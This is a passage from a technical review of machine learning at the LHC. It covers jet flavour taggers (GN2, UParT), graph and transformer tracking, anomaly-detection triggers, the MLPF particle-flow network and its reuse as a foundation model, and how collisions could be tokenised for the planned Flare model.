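GN2 is the tagger that ATLAS uses for data from the 2022–2026 run. The ATLAS Collaboration describes it in *Transforming jet flavour tagging at ATLAS* (2025). Its input is up to 40 tracks per jet, each with its momentum, direction and displacement from the collision point, together with the momentum and direction of the jet. A transformer with four layers and about 2.3 million parameters processes the tracks, and a weighted average then combines them into one representation of the jet. From this the network computes the probabilities that it is a bottom jet ($p_b$), a charm jet ($p_c$), a tau jet ($p_\tau$) or a light jet ($p_u$). ATLAS combines the four into one score:

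$$D_b = \log p_b - \log\left(f_u\,p_u + f_\tau\,p_\tau + f_c\,p_c\right)$$

The constants $f_u$, $f_\tau$ and $f_c$ add up to one and determine how strongly the score penalises each kind of background.

GN2 also learns two other tasks during training. For each track, it predicts one of seven origins, including pileup, the main collision, the decay of a bottom hadron, and the decay of a charm hadron that came from a bottom hadron. For each pair of tracks, it predicts whether they started at the same vertex. A simple grouping algorithm then combines the matching pairs into complete vertices. The correct answers used in training come from simulation.

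All three tasks share the same transformer, and training minimises a weighted sum of their errors. This pushes the network towards representing the decays inside the jet. When ATLAS removed both extra tasks, the rejection of charm and light jets fell by up to 30%. Restoring either one recovered most of the loss, probably because a track's origin and its vertex are closely related. The extra outputs also make the network easier to check. For example, the vertices it found in simulated bottom jets had nearly the right masses, although it was not trained to predict mass.

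In real collisions, when both algorithms correctly identify 70% of bottom jets, GN2 rejects charm jets 3.5 times as well as DL1d and light jets 1.8 times as well. The balance between these gains depends partly on ATLAS's choice of $f_c$, which was 0.2 for GN2 and 0.018 for DL1d. With a smaller $f_c$, GN2 would reject more light jets and fewer charm jets.

GN2's successor, GN3, is still in development. It also takes in neutral particles. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026) reports that, in simulated top-quark events, GN3 rejects charm jets about 1.8 times as well as GN2 and light jets about 2.3 times as well. *Multi-task, Multi-modal Transformers for Jet Flavour Tagging in ATLAS* (Froch, 2026) gives the gain as a 5.2-percentage-point increase in efficiency for bottom jets at the same rejection. By the time Flare is ready, it will probably have to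 outperform GN3 or a newer tool.

### UParT

The current CMS tagger, UParT, is a version of Particle Transformer that takes particles and reconstructed vertices as input. It identifies bottom, charm and strange jets as well as hadronic tau decays, and also predicts a correction to the jet's energy and the uncertainty of that energy. During training, CMS distorts the inputs in the direction that most increases the network's error, to make the tagger less sensitive to small flaws in the simulation. Version 2, which CMS introduced for the 2024 data, has 5.7 million parameters and was trained on 70 million jets.

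CMS's *Flavour tagging performance of the updated Unified Particle Transformer algorithm* (2025) compares several generations of taggers on the same simulated top-quark events:

| Tagger | Bottom-jet efficiency at rejection 100 | At rejection 1,000 | At rejection 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepJet | 82.8% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
| ParticleNet | 85.8% | 70.6% | 51.2% |
| UParT v1 | 85.4% | 71.8% | 56.5% |
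| UParT v2 | 85.9% | 73.4% | 59.6% |

UParT v2 is practically no better than ParticleNet at a rejection of 100, but it finds 8.4 percentage points more of the bottom jets at a rejection of 10,000. The improvement therefore matters mainly to searches with very large backgrounds. CMS finds that, at a fixed efficiency of 70%, UParT v2 rejects light jets 11 times as well as DeepJet and charm jets five times as well. Ratios like these can overstate the difference a new tagger makes for someone who uses a loose threshold, and the same caution will apply to any results for Flare.

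ATLAS has also moved from decision trees to transformers for the harder problem of separating quark jets from gluon jets. The older method used little more than the jet's width and number of tracks. According to *Classifying hadronic objects in ATLAS with ML/AI algorithms* (2026), the best tagger is now DeParT, a transformer that uses the individual particles in the jet.

### Graph networks for tracking

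Tracking efficiency is the share of real particles that the program finds. The fake rate is the share of reconstructed tracks that match no real particle.

The best-developed machine-learning method treats hits as points in a graph and possible links between them as edges. The Exa.TrkX collaboration developed it, and ATLAS is adapting it for the ITk, its new HL-LHC tracker. *ATLAS ITk GNN Track Reconstruction Chain* (Vallier, 2025) describes the steps. One event contains about 300,000 three-dimensional points, and linking all of them would create tens of billions of edges, so the program keeps only plausible links. It can select these using either a lookup table of sensor combinations that real tracks crossed in 90,000 simulated events, or a small neural network that places hits from the same particle close together in a latent space.

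This first selection can be very loose. In *Reconstruction of Large Radius Tracks with the Exa.TrkX pipeline* (2022), it kept 99.9% of the true links, but only 5.7% of the links it kept were true.

A graph neural network, trained only to predict whether two hits belong to the same particle, then scores each link. In a process called message passing, the network updates each hit's features using information from the hits linked to it. ATLAS repeats this eight times, so information can travel across eight links, about the length of a typical track with nine hits. The program removes links with low scores and follows the remaining ones to obtain track candidates. A conventional fit completes the tracks.

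In simulation at a pileup of 200, ATLAS's network keeps 98.2% of the true links, and 92.6% of the links it keeps are true. Vallier calls the resulting tracking competitive with the Kalman filter. But ATLAS had to lower the usual minimum number of hits in the central region from nine to seven, because a point in the outer layers requires signals from two sensors and is lost if either signal is missing. ATLAS also excluded electrons from the training targets. Efficiency drops somewhat at high momentum because the training sample contained few high-momentum tracks.

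The three track-finding steps together take 510 milliseconds on a GPU with the lookup table, and 731 with the learned alternative. The last step once took 42 seconds and now takes 118 milliseconds. *High Performance Graph Segmentation for ATLAS GNN Track Reconstruction* (2024) gives about one second for ATLAS's conventional fast tracking on one ordinary processor core. But a GPU costs far more than a single core, so the comparison does not yet show that the network saves money. Graph networks may have an advantage in the long run because their computing time grows almost in proportion to the number of hits, while that of conventional methods often grows with the square of that number or faster. Correia (2024), in *Graph Neural Network-Based Pipeline for Track Finding in the Velo at LHCb*, makes this argument for a similar pipeline at LHCb, another LHC experiment. That pipeline cut the fake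 rate from over 2% to below 1%, but its developers had not yet measured its speed in the trigger.

### Transformers for tracking

A transformer can assign hits to tracks without a graph, provided it doesn't compute attention between every pair of hits. The model in *Transformers for Charged Particle Track Reconstruction in High Energy Physics* (Van Stroud, Duckett and colleagues, 2024) sorts the hits by their angle around the beam and computes attention only between each hit and about a thousand neighbours in that order. For 60,000 hits, this cuts the number of pairs from 3.6 billion to about 61 million. It works because an energetic particle follows a nearly straight path, so its hits lie at similar angles.

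A first network discards hits that don't belong to any track of interest. A second network has a fixed number of "queries", each of which can represent one track. For each query, it predicts whether the track exists, which hits belong to it, and what momentum the particle had. The network can assign the same hit to two queries, which is useful when two particles pass through the same spot on a sensor.

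On TrackML, a public simulated dataset with 200 collisions per event, Van Stroud and colleagues' best transformer found 97% of the target tracks in about 100 milliseconds, with a fake rate of 0.6%. It used only the tracker's innermost layers, where a particle leaves four to six hits, so its speed can't be compared directly with ATLAS's 510 milliseconds for the whole tracker. Another transformer, in *TrackFormers Part 2* (2025), finds about 90% of tracks in less than 100 milliseconds, but in much easier events with only 200 to 500 tracks each.

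ATLAS has tried the query-based design inside very energetic jets, where its standard tracking performs poorly when particles overlap. According to Giacalone, the transformer's efficiency in simulated jets above 1,000 GeV stays close to 80%, while that of standard tracking falls below 60%. ATLAS plans further studies before it considers using the method routinely.

Until recently, networks were also less precise than conventional fits at measuring a track once they had found it. *Fast and Precise Learned Charged-Particle Trajectory Regression at the Large Hadron Collider* (2026) describes a network that matches the precision of a Kalman filter without extrapolating the track step by step through the detector. The network must instead learn the detector's geometry, material and magnetic field during training, so it would need retraining if the detector changed.

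### Finding the unexpected in the trigger

The CMS trigger begins with a hardware stage called Level-1, which receives 40 million bunch crossings per second and has a few microseconds to decide whether to keep each one. Most of its rules select particular signatures, such as an energetic muon, and any event that fits none of the rules is permanently lost. CMS therefore added AXOL1TL, a neural network that detects anomalies.

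AXOL1TL is based on an autoencoder, a network with two halves. The encoder compresses the input into a few numbers, and the decoder tries to restore the original from them. Training minimises the squared difference between the original values $x_i$ and the restored values $x_i'$:

$$\text{error} = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')^2$$

The compressed version is too short to hold everything, so the network has to use patterns that most events share. If ordinary events contained two jets with equal momentum, the encoder could store one number for both. For jets of 80 and 80 GeV, the decoder would return 80 and 80, with no error. For jets of 80 and 30 GeV, it might return 55 and 55, with an error of $25^2 + 25^2 = 1250$. The trigger keeps events with errors above a threshold.

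*Testing a Neural Network for Anomaly Detection in the CMS Global Trigger* (2023) lists the network's inputs as the missing momentum, four electron or photon candidates, four muons and ten jets, each described by its transverse momentum and two angles. CMS trains the network on real collisions recorded without selection, nearly all of them ordinary. The training needs no labels or simulation.

Earlier versions of AXOL1TL saved time by running only the encoder on the chip. This works because training places common events near the centre of the compressed space, so an event's distance from the centre can serve as its score. Giacalone reports that the fifth version, introduced in 2025, uses the squared error instead. At the same total trigger rate, it finds more events than the fourth version for most of the simulated new-physics signals CMS tested. *Unsupervised and lightly supervised learning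 in particle physics* (2024) gives a computing time of 50 nanoseconds for the 2023 version.

A high score only means that an event is rare, and known processes can be rare too. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) reports that the familiar Z boson stands out clearly in the muon pairs that AXOL1TL selects. So the trigger collects real physics and not only detector faults, but physicists still have to search the selected events for anything new.

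CMS also runs CICADA, which scores the energy pattern in the calorimeters before the trigger has identified any particles. A large autoencoder would be too slow for the trigger, so CMS trained a much smaller network to predict the autoencoder's score. Flare will certainly be too big for Level-1, but this kind of training could transfer part of its ability to a small network that fits. ATLAS has deployed a similar anomaly trigger, GELATO, but its first stage has so far run at only 1 event per second, against a target of 500.

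The later, software-based stage of the CMS trigger has more time and runs a reduced version of ParticleNet to identify jets from bottom quarks. *Machine learning in online and offline reconstruction and identification with CMS* (Sarkar, 2026) found that ParticleNet's efficiency stayed stable throughout 2024, although radiation was ageing the tracker.

### Electrons, taus and energies

An electron often radiates photons on its way through the tracker, so its energy reaches the calorimeter in several clusters. CMS used to group these clusters with a fixed geometric rule. A neural network called DeepSuperCluster now uses their shapes and positions to group them, and it measures photon energies more precisely than the old rule did.

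A tau lepton that decays to hadrons looks like a narrow jet. CMS identifies these decays with DeepTau, a convolutional network that uses the particles in and around the candidate. ParticleNet replaced DeepTau in the trigger in 2025, but DeepTau remains the standard for later analysis. Mastrapasqua finds that ParticleNet and UParT have several advantages over DeepTau and some limitations.

ParticleNet gives a better jet energy resolution than UParT v2, the newest network. CMS attributes the difference to UParT v2's training simulation, which included a 2023 fault in part of the innermost tracker, while the test simulated the detector as it was in 2024. LHCb still corrects the energies of bottom and charm jets with boosted decision trees.

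Networks have made less progress in clustering and particle flow. ALICE, the LHC experiment for heavy-ion collisions, has tested a network that discards up to 18% of the clusters in its main tracking detector without harming the particle signals ALICE checked. CMS has built a machine-learning version of particle flow, called MLPF, but has not put it into regular use.

### The case for and against separate tools

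Each of these networks needs its own training data, labels and calibration. Training takes fairly little computing time. GN2 needed roughly 300 hours on one Nvidia A100 chip. Calibration probably takes more work, because physicists have to measure how the tagger performs in real collisions. For bottom jets, ATLAS selects top-quark pairs with one electron and one muon, a sample that is about 90% pure. It gets charm jets from W bosons in other top-quark events, and light jets from events with a Z boson. GN2 has five standard thresholds, and each needs separate corrections for the three types of jet. That makes 15 sets of corrections, each split into ranges of jet momentum.

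Each new tagger needs its own calibration. ATLAS had already presented GN3 when it released two calibrations of GN2 for the 2022–2026 run in July 2026: *Measurement of the $b$-jet identification efficiency in dileptonic $t\bar{t}$ events* (2026) and *Simultaneous efficiency measurements of $b$- and $c$-jets in $t\bar{t}$ events* (2026).

Separate networks also have to learn some of the same things. DeepTau and UParT each learn what a tau decay looks like, and neither can use the other's latent representation. Today's taggers classify each jet without information from the rest of the event. *PanopTag* (Qureshi, 2026) tries to remove this limitation by tagging all jets together. Tracking errors also limit the taggers. GN2's performance starts to fall for jets above about 200 GeV, partly because their tracks crowd together and the tracking program handles them less well.

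The experiments have already started to merge tools. UParT combines jet tagging, tau identification and energy correction, and ATLAS has reused GN2's design to identify energetic Higgs bosons and to tag jets in the trigger. These steps are modest compared with Flare. GN2 adds almost nothing to ATLAS's processing time, but Flare will be about 76,000 times its size if it has as many parameters as GPT-3.

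Physicists can test, calibrate and replace separate tools one at a time, which is also McKeown's argument for doing particle flow in stages. ATLAS can try a graph network for finding tracks and keep its conventional method of fitting them. CMS can use UParT v2 to tag jets and still take the jets' energies from ParticleNet. Physicists can also design each network for its hardware, from a trigger chip that has 50 nanoseconds to run it to a computing centre with no strict time limit.

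Flare could keep some of this flexibility if each task had its own head on a shared backbone. Physicists could then calibrate the bottom-jet output much as they calibrate GN2 today. But retraining the backbone would change the outputs for every task, so the experiments would have to repeat all of their calibrations.

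## Can one neural network do particle-flow reconstruction?

CMS physicists and their collaborators have already built a single neural network that does the middle part of what Flare is planned to do. Machine-learned particle flow, or MLPF, takes all of an event's tracks and calorimeter clusters and returns the list of particles, which CMS otherwise produces with hand-written linking rules. Pata, Duarte and colleagues (2021) described the first version in *MLPF*. Maurizio Pierini, who now speaks for CERN about Flare, was a co-author.

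In 2026, the CMS Collaboration presented a much more realistic version in *Full event interpretation with machine-learning-based particle-flow reconstruction in the CMS detector*. In simulation, this version measured many jets more precisely than the standard program, and the two gave similar results on a small sample of real collisions.

### One answer for each track or cluster

A neural network usually has a fixed number of outputs, but nobody knows beforehand how many particles an event contains. Pata and colleagues therefore had the network produce one output for each input element, which is either a track or a cluster. The output is either "no particle" or a momentum and one of five particle types: charged hadron, neutral hadron, photon, electron or muon. The elements that are assigned a type make up the particle list.

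In the earlier example, a 10 GeV track points to an 18 GeV cluster. If a charged and a neutral hadron overlapped, the correct answer is a 10 GeV charged hadron for the track and an 8 GeV neutral hadron for the cluster. If a single pion caused both signals, the correct answer for the cluster is "no particle".

The standard program chooses between these by comparing the 8 GeV excess with the calorimeter's uncertainty. MLPF can use more information than that. In the CMS version, the input for a cluster includes its position, its timing, its energy in each calorimeter, and how widely that energy spreads in each layer. The input for a track includes the track's momentum and the uncertainty on it, the number of hits, its closest approach to the beam line, and its direction where it would enter each calorimeter.

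To use a track when judging a cluster, the network has to connect the two. A simulated event with 200 collisions contained about 4,900 tracks and clusters, or 24 million possible pairs, so the 2021 version, a graph network, first sorted the elements into bins of 128 that were likely to belong together. It then linked each element to its 16 nearest neighbours in the bin. This kept the running time roughly proportional to the size of the event, at about 50 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card.

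That first network found 90.8% of neutral hadrons, compared with 88.3% for a rule-based algorithm, and produced slightly fewer false ones. However, the simulation left out particle showers and the photons that electrons radiate, and the rule-based algorithm, which was built into the simulation program, was much simpler than the one CMS uses.

Later versions are transformers, which compute an attention weight for every pair. They use FlashAttention, which gives the same result as ordinary attention but computes it in small blocks inside the GPU's fastest memory, without storing the full table of weights. The number of multiplications still grows with the square of the input size, but memory use no longer does. Mokhtar, Pata and colleagues (2025) compared the two designs in *Fine-tuning machine-learned particle-flow reconstruction for new detector geometries in future colliders*, and the transformer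 reached a much lower training error in the same time.

So full attention is practical for the roughly 5,000 tracks and clusters of a CMS event. If Flare started from 100,000 hits instead, it would have to process 400 times as many pairs.

### What counts as the right answer

Simulation supplies the labels, but the generator's particle list is a poor training target because some particles fly out along the beam pipe and others have too little energy to register. The CMS Collaboration therefore includes only particles that left hits in the detector, directly or through their decay products. These include particles from pileup, the other collisions that overlap with the one of interest. MLPF reconstructs all of them, and a separate conventional program then discards charged particles from pileup and scales down neutral ones that probably came from it.

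Each target particle must also belong to exactly one input element. A charged particle is assigned to its track, and a neutral particle to the cluster where it deposited the most energy. If several particles share a cluster, CMS adds their energies and uses the type of the largest contributor. If the tracking program missed a charged hadron, CMS relabels it as neutral, because without a track the network's input doesn't show that the hadron was charged.

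These choices keep the training stable, but they also mean that MLPF doesn't learn to correct mistakes made by earlier programs, such as by dividing a cluster that contains two photons or recovering a lost track. In CMS's public summary of the work, the developer Eric Wulff says that MLPF "reduces human bias in reconstruction" by learning directly from simulated collisions. MLPF does remove the hand-written linking rules, but people still decided which particles count and where each one belongs, so some of the human judgement has moved from the program into the training target.

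A network that learns to reproduce a good target could still improve a lot on conventional particle flow. In the 2025 study, which used simulated electron–positron collisions, jets built from the target particles were much closer to the true jets than jets from conventional particle flow were.

During training, the network minimises a sum of three errors over all tracks and clusters $i$:

$$L = \sum_i \left[L_{\text{exists}} + L_{\text{type}} + L_{\text{momentum}}\right]$$

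The first term measures how well the network predicts whether the element should yield a particle. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, so it falls from 2.3 when that probability is 10% to 0.1 when it is 90%. The second term does the same for the particle type, but gives less weight to easy cases. Otherwise the common types would dominate the training and the network would learn little about rare ones.

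The third term is the squared error of the direction, the transverse momentum and the energy. For the last two, the network predicts a correction to the measured value instead of the value itself:

$$E' = \ln\frac{E_{\text{particle}}}{E_{\text{element}}}$$

In the example, the 18 GeV cluster should yield a neutral hadron of 8 GeV, so the correct value is $\ln(8/18) = -0.81$. Such logarithms stay small whether a particle has 2 GeV or 2,000 GeV. But a 10% error counts the same for both particles, although an error on the 2,000 GeV particle affects the energy of a jet far more. CMS therefore weights these errors by $\sqrt{p_T}$, which makes a 100 GeV particle count ten times as much as a 1 GeV particle.

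None of the three terms involves jets or missing momentum. Any improvement in those comes from better individual particles.

### Training and simulated results at CMS

CMS trained and validated the network on 16.5 million fully simulated events, split equally among top-quark pairs, ordinary multijet events, and Z bosons that decay to tau leptons. Only 1.5 million of these events included pileup, with 55 to 75 extra collisions each. Training took about 60 hours on eight AMD graphics processors. The network has a few million parameters, about as many as the jet tagger UParT. Its developers saw no benefit from adding layers or training longer, but more training events helped, especially with rare cases.

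They trained it on simulations of the detector as it was in 2023 and tested it on simulations for 2024, at a slightly different collision energy. For jets between 30 and 100 GeV, the energy resolution was 10–20% better than with standard particle flow. Giacalone puts the largest improvement at about 25%. CMS typically measures a jet of 100 GeV to within about 10 GeV, so a 10–20% improvement would reduce the error to 8 or 9 GeV. The advantage shrinks at higher momentum, which the CMS Collaboration attributes to a shortage of energetic jets in the training sample.

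The results for individual particles are more mixed. MLPF finds more neutral hadrons than the standard program without producing more false ones. This is probably the most useful gain, because neutral hadrons have no track to correct the calorimeter's measurement. MLPF also finds more charged hadrons and photons, but with slightly more false ones. It misses a few more electrons, mainly because it mistakes some low-energy electrons for charged hadrons. Its results for muons are about the same as the standard program's.

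MLPF did not improve the measurement of missing momentum. The two programs mostly agree, but MLPF produces somewhat more events with very large values. This happens even in multijet events, which contain little real missing momentum, so many of the extra large values are probably errors. Physicists search for invisible particles in events with these large values. However, the CMS Collaboration compared the two programs' values before calibration, and dedicated networks that correct missing momentum could still run on MLPF's output.

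### Is it faster?

MLPF takes about 20 milliseconds per event on an Nvidia L4 GPU, including data transfer to and from the chip. Standard particle flow takes about 110 milliseconds on an ordinary processor. The two figures come from different hardware, though CMS describes MLPF as much faster in its public summary. On one thread of an ordinary processor, MLPF needs a few seconds per event, many times longer than standard particle flow.

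MLPF's main advantage is that it can run on GPUs. The standard algorithm processes each event in many steps that depend on earlier ones, and nobody has produced a complete and efficient GPU version of it. MLPF's running time also varies little between events, even crowded ones that slow the standard program down. In the test, one L4 chip processed 64 events in parallel and was only 5–10% busy.

For now the time saved would be small, since particle flow takes up a fairly small part of CMS's total reconstruction time. Existing programs would still do the tracking and clustering that come before MLPF. The CMS Collaboration expects the breakdown of reconstruction time to change at the HL-LHC, where events will be larger. It estimates that one L4 GPU could process about 40 events in parallel at a pileup of 200, but it has not yet measured how many more events a whole computer could process with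 MLPF than without it.

### The test on recorded collisions

The CMS Collaboration then ran both programs on the same small set of collisions from 2024. It selected events with two jets flying in nearly opposite directions. The momenta of two such jets should roughly balance, so the size of the imbalance shows how precisely each program measures them, even without labels.

The imbalance was about the same with both programs, which is good evidence that MLPF works on real detector signals, although it was trained only on simulated ones. The result doesn't confirm the 10–20% improvement. The sample was not well suited to testing it, because the trigger had required one jet above 125 GeV and the largest gains in simulation are below 100 GeV. Large values of missing momentum were again somewhat more common with MLPF.

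CERN's *From particle flow to learned reconstruction at CMS* describes machine learning for whole events as having reached "operational reality". Giacalone more cautiously lists MLPF among the proof-of-concept and research projects for the HL-LHC. CMS still has to retrain the network for the upgraded detector and for two to three times as much pileup, and compare its results on many more kinds of real events with simulation. The software CMS uses to run the network supports FlashAttention only on Nvidia chips, so it needs work before MLPF can run efficiently on other GPUs. CERN adds that physicists will want good diagnostic tools before they replace rules they understand with a network they can't easily inspect.

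Even then, MLPF would replace only one step in the chain. Physicists can switch it on with a single setting in the CMS software, and jet clustering and later steps run unchanged on its particle list. This makes testing convenient, but the later steps still receive the same kind of list, with the same information missing.

### Using what the network knows besides the list

In the June 2026 study, Mokhtar and colleagues tried to recover some of that information. Just before MLPF produces a particle's type and momentum, it represents the particle internally as 2,048 numbers, 1,024 for identifying it and 1,024 for measuring it. The software normally discards these numbers. Mokhtar and colleagues passed them to three other networks, which identify jets, correct jet energies and estimate missing momentum.

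For the new study, Mokhtar and colleagues used the 52-million-parameter MLPF network from the 2025 study and kept all its weights frozen. Its developers had trained it on simulated electron–positron collisions in one proposed detector and then adapted it to another, called CLD. Its training had included no labels for jet flavour, true jet energy or true missing momentum, so anything it had learned that was useful for predicting them had to be a by-product of learning particle flow.

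Since 2,048 numbers per particle would be unwieldy, the researchers compressed them to 128 using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most and keeps only each particle's position along them. The 128 directions account for 55% of the variation. The compression used no information about the three tasks, so a method designed for them would probably do better.

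The three networks trained on 350,000 simulated top-quark pairs, which contained 1.82 million usable jets. None of these events had been used to train MLPF. For each task, Mokhtar and colleagues compared a baseline that received the usual particle features with the same design plus the 128 numbers. For jets the baseline was ParticleNet, with the track displacements and other variables that physicists normally calculate for it. For missing momentum it was DeepMET, a CMS network that replaces the plain sum over particles with a weighted one:

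$$\vec p^{\,\mathrm{miss}} = -\sum_i \left(w_i\,\vec p_i + \vec b_i\right)$$

DeepMET assigns each particle a weight $w_i$ and a small shift $\vec b_i$. For example, a neutral hadron whose energy is uncertain can count for less than a well-measured muon.

| Measure | Baseline | Baseline plus 128 numbers | Full network, 128 numbers only | One linear layer, 128 numbers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom jets found when 1% of light jets pass | 88% | about 91% | 83% | 74% |
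| Bottom jets found when 1% of charm jets pass | 66% | about 72% | 60% | 47% |
| Spread of measured jet energy (middle half of jets) | 0.057 | 0.052 | 0.052 | 0.059 |
| Error in transverse missing momentum | reference | 15–20% smaller | about 12% smaller | 2–5% smaller |

The extra numbers helped in every task and reduced the amount of training data needed. The missing-momentum network with the extra numbers did better when trained on 50,000 events than the baseline trained on all 350,000. After training on 100,000 jets, the tagger with the extra numbers separated bottom from charm jets almost as well as the baseline trained on 1.82 million.

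### A single linear layer

The last column of the table shows the results of a test called a linear probe. It replaces the task-specific network with one layer that multiplies each of the 128 numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Such a layer can't learn complicated patterns, so it works well only if MLPF has already arranged the relevant information in a simple form.

For missing momentum, the linear layer calculates each particle's weight in the sum from the 128 numbers. It has 129 parameters, about 35 times fewer than DeepMET, but gives better results. The comparison slightly favors the linear layer because it leaves out the 52-million-parameter network that produces the 128 numbers. The average weights make physical sense: 0.995 for charged hadrons, 0.973 for muons, 0.926 for electrons (which lose energy by radiating photons), and 0.902 for neutral hadrons.

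The weights also vary among particles of the same type, most of all among neutral hadrons. This suggests that MLPF's internal numbers contain some measure of how reliable each particle is, which the ordinary list does not include.

The linear layer does much worse at jet tagging, partly because it averages the numbers over all particles in a jet, which obscures the few displaced tracks that matter most. But a full ParticleNet that received only the 128 numbers also scored below the baseline, at 83% and 60%. MLPF receives each track's basic displacement, but not the more refined variables that physicists calculate from the displacement, its uncertainty and the direction of the jet.

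The study casts some doubt on Pierini's hope that every analysis could start from Flare's description of the event, because the best tagger still needed variables that physicists had chosen by hand. MLPF did not learn these variables for itself, though a larger model trained on more tasks might.

### How convincing are the gains?

A network that receives 128 more inputs per particle also has more parameters, which alone could have improved the results. To check this, Mokhtar and colleagues widened the baselines until they had as many parameters as the networks with the extra inputs. The larger baselines did no better than the original ones, and the larger tagger did slightly worse. They trained each larger baseline only once but chose the best of five runs for the other networks, so chance may explain some of that drop, but it is unlikely to have hidden gains as large as those in the table.

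The control does not rule out that some of the improvement comes from details about each cluster, such as its shape, that MLPF receives and the baselines don't. If so, physicists could get part of the improvement by adding cluster shapes to the usual inputs. But Mokhtar and colleagues also found signs of a less simple explanation. When they set the extra numbers for all neutral particles to zero, the tagger became noticeably worse at separating bottom from charm jets. They suspect that attention across the whole event lets MLPF describe the neutral particles from a chain of decays together, which separate entries in a list cannot do.

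Mokhtar and colleagues conclude that MLPF is a foundation model. Hallin's condition is that a pretrained network must do better at the later task than the same network without pretraining. To show that MLPF meets this condition, someone would still have to train the full 52-million-parameter network directly on jet tagging or missing momentum and show that it does worse than the pretrained one.

The biggest uncertainty is whether the results carry over to the LHC. The simulated collisions were between electrons and positrons, which have no internal parts, so they were much cleaner than proton collisions. They also contained no pileup. An event had about 50 tracks and 92 clusters on average, compared with about 5,000 tracks and clusters in a CMS event. All training and test events were top-quark pairs in a detector that does not exist yet, and the collision position was taken from the simulation,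 with a small random error added, rather than reconstructed. The baselines are also older than the best taggers now in use at ATLAS and CMS.

Pileup might hide the subtle information that helped here, or it might make a measure of each particle's reliability more valuable, since many particles would come from the wrong collision. CMS already has an MLPF network trained on its own detector with 55 to 75 extra collisions, so physicists could repeat the study there without waiting for Flare.

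## How can a collision be turned into training material for a foundation model?

MLPF learned particle flow from tracks and clusters that were each labeled with a correct answer. A foundation model can also learn from tasks that need no labels, and it can take in a collision in several forms, from single hits to whole jets. CERN and Mistral have not published which input format or training task they chose for Flare. In the 2025 proposal that may have led to Flare, Wuchterl planned to study training both with and without labels. Physicists have already tried the main options in smaller models, most of which handle only jets.

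### What should one token be?

The choice of token determines how much detail the network receives and, because attention covers every pair of tokens, how much computing each event takes.

| Token | Typical number | Pairs | What the network no longer receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracker hit | 100,000 per event at the HL-LHC | 10 billion | almost nothing |
| Track or calorimeter cluster | 5,000 per event today | 25 million | single hits and cells |
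| Particle in a jet | 50 per jet | 2,500 | also the rest of the event |
| Whole jet, electron or muon | about 10 per event | 100 | also the structure inside each jet |

Flare's first phase will probably use particles, as most jet models do. For whole events, tracks and clusters are the practical choice, as in MLPF.

Grouping small signals into patches is a possible compromise. In *Prompting Particle Physics*, Kakati, Murnane and colleagues (2026) treated the calorimeter around a jet as a stack of six images and cut these into 156 patches, most of them 8 by 8 cells. That was more than the number of cells containing energy, which averaged only about 135 per jet. Patches should help more at high pileup, when far more cells contain energy.

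The particles in a jet have no natural order, so jet models can leave out the position number that language models add to each token. Attention then treats the particles as an unordered set. Some training tasks still need an order, and for these physicists usually sort the particles by transverse momentum. This order is only a convention, and a small measurement error can swap two particles with similar momenta.

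### Numbers or codes?

Each particle comes with a few measured values, such as its transverse momentum, two angles relative to the jet, its type and the displacement of its track. The network can take these numbers directly. In slides on the jet model OmniLearn, Mikuni describes this as the more natural option for particle physics because it avoids losing information. Certain values are missing from some datasets, so OmniLearn's training occasionally sets those values to zero, and the model learns to work without them.

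The alternative is to imitate a language model's fixed vocabulary, using a method called vector quantisation. An encoder network first turns the particle's values into a short list of numbers $z$. A program then looks up the most similar entry in a learned table, the codebook, whose entries are $e_1, e_2, \dots$:

$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert z - e_j \rVert$$

The particle's code is the entry number $k$. A decoder network turns the entry back into approximate physical values. The encoder, codebook and decoder are trained together before pretraining begins.

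Codes are useful mainly as outputs for the network to predict. Suppose a missing particle is equally likely to lie on the left or the right of the jet's axis. A network that minimises the squared error does best by predicting the average position, which is on the axis, even though the particle is never there. A network that predicts codes can instead assign 50% probability to a code on the left and 50% to one on the right. Codes also put tracks, clusters and cells into the same format, so one network can handle them all.

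The drawback of converting particles into codes is lost precision. In *OmniJet-α*, Birk, Hallin and Kasieczka (2024) encoded and decoded simulated top-quark jets, then compared the jets' masses before and after. The typical error was 8.3 GeV with 512 codes and 4.0 GeV with 8,192. They also trained classifiers to tell ten types of jet apart. Larger codebooks improved the results, though little beyond 4,096 codes, and even with 8,192 the classifiers did worse on decoded particles than on the originals.

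Kakati and colleagues get more precision from small codebooks by using several in a row, each of which encodes the error left by the previous one. For example, if the first codebook contains 10, 20 and 30, the closest entry to a value of 18.3 is 20, which leaves an error of −1.7. A second codebook with −2, 0 and 2 reduces the error to 0.3, and a third with −0.3, 0 and 0.3 removes it. Together, these nine entries can describe 27 different values. For tracks, they use three codebooks of 256 entries each, which allow almost 17 million combinations.

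Even so, coding and decoding with their calorimeter codes left the total energy in the cells 2.5% too low for the typical jet and more than 8% too low for a sixth of jets. For comparison, CMS measures the energy of a 100 GeV jet to within about 10%. Their track codes cover sideways displacements of only up to 0.2 mm. Bottom-quark tagging relies on displaced tracks, so a tagger would probably need a wider range.

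A fixed grid is simpler than a learned codebook, but it needs about 64,000 codes to match the precision of 8,192 learned ones. The grid also makes it easier to calculate a probability density for the real, continuous values, because a code's probability can be divided by the known volume of its cell. *SURFing to the Fundamental Limit of Jet Tagging* (2025) points out that learned codes divide the space into irregular regions of unknown volume, which makes this calculation difficult.

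Physicists can also combine the two approaches. In *Enhancing next token prediction based pre-training for jet foundation models*, Birk, Hallin and colleagues (2025) gave their network continuous values as input and used codes only for what it had to predict. It matched a version with coded input at generating jets and was much better at classifying them. Flare could do the same and keep the full precision of the detector's measurements in its input.

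### Learning from labels

Particle Transformer's pretraining is ordinary supervised classification. Its dataset, JetClass, contains 100 million simulated training jets of ten types, one from light quarks or gluons and nine from decays of top quarks and W, Z and Higgs bosons. The network gives each type a probability, and training minimises

$$L = -\log p(\text{correct type})$$

Afterwards, physicists can fine-tune the network to classify jets from another dataset. This approach suits tagging well, but the loss only rewards the network for keeping details that help separate the ten types.

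### Filling in a jet of four particles

Other pretraining tasks are self-supervised, meaning they take their answers from the jet itself. A jet might contain four particles, A to D, with transverse momenta of 60, 25, 10 and 5 GeV. Their codes in a codebook of 8,192 entries might be 412, 87, 1930 and 655.

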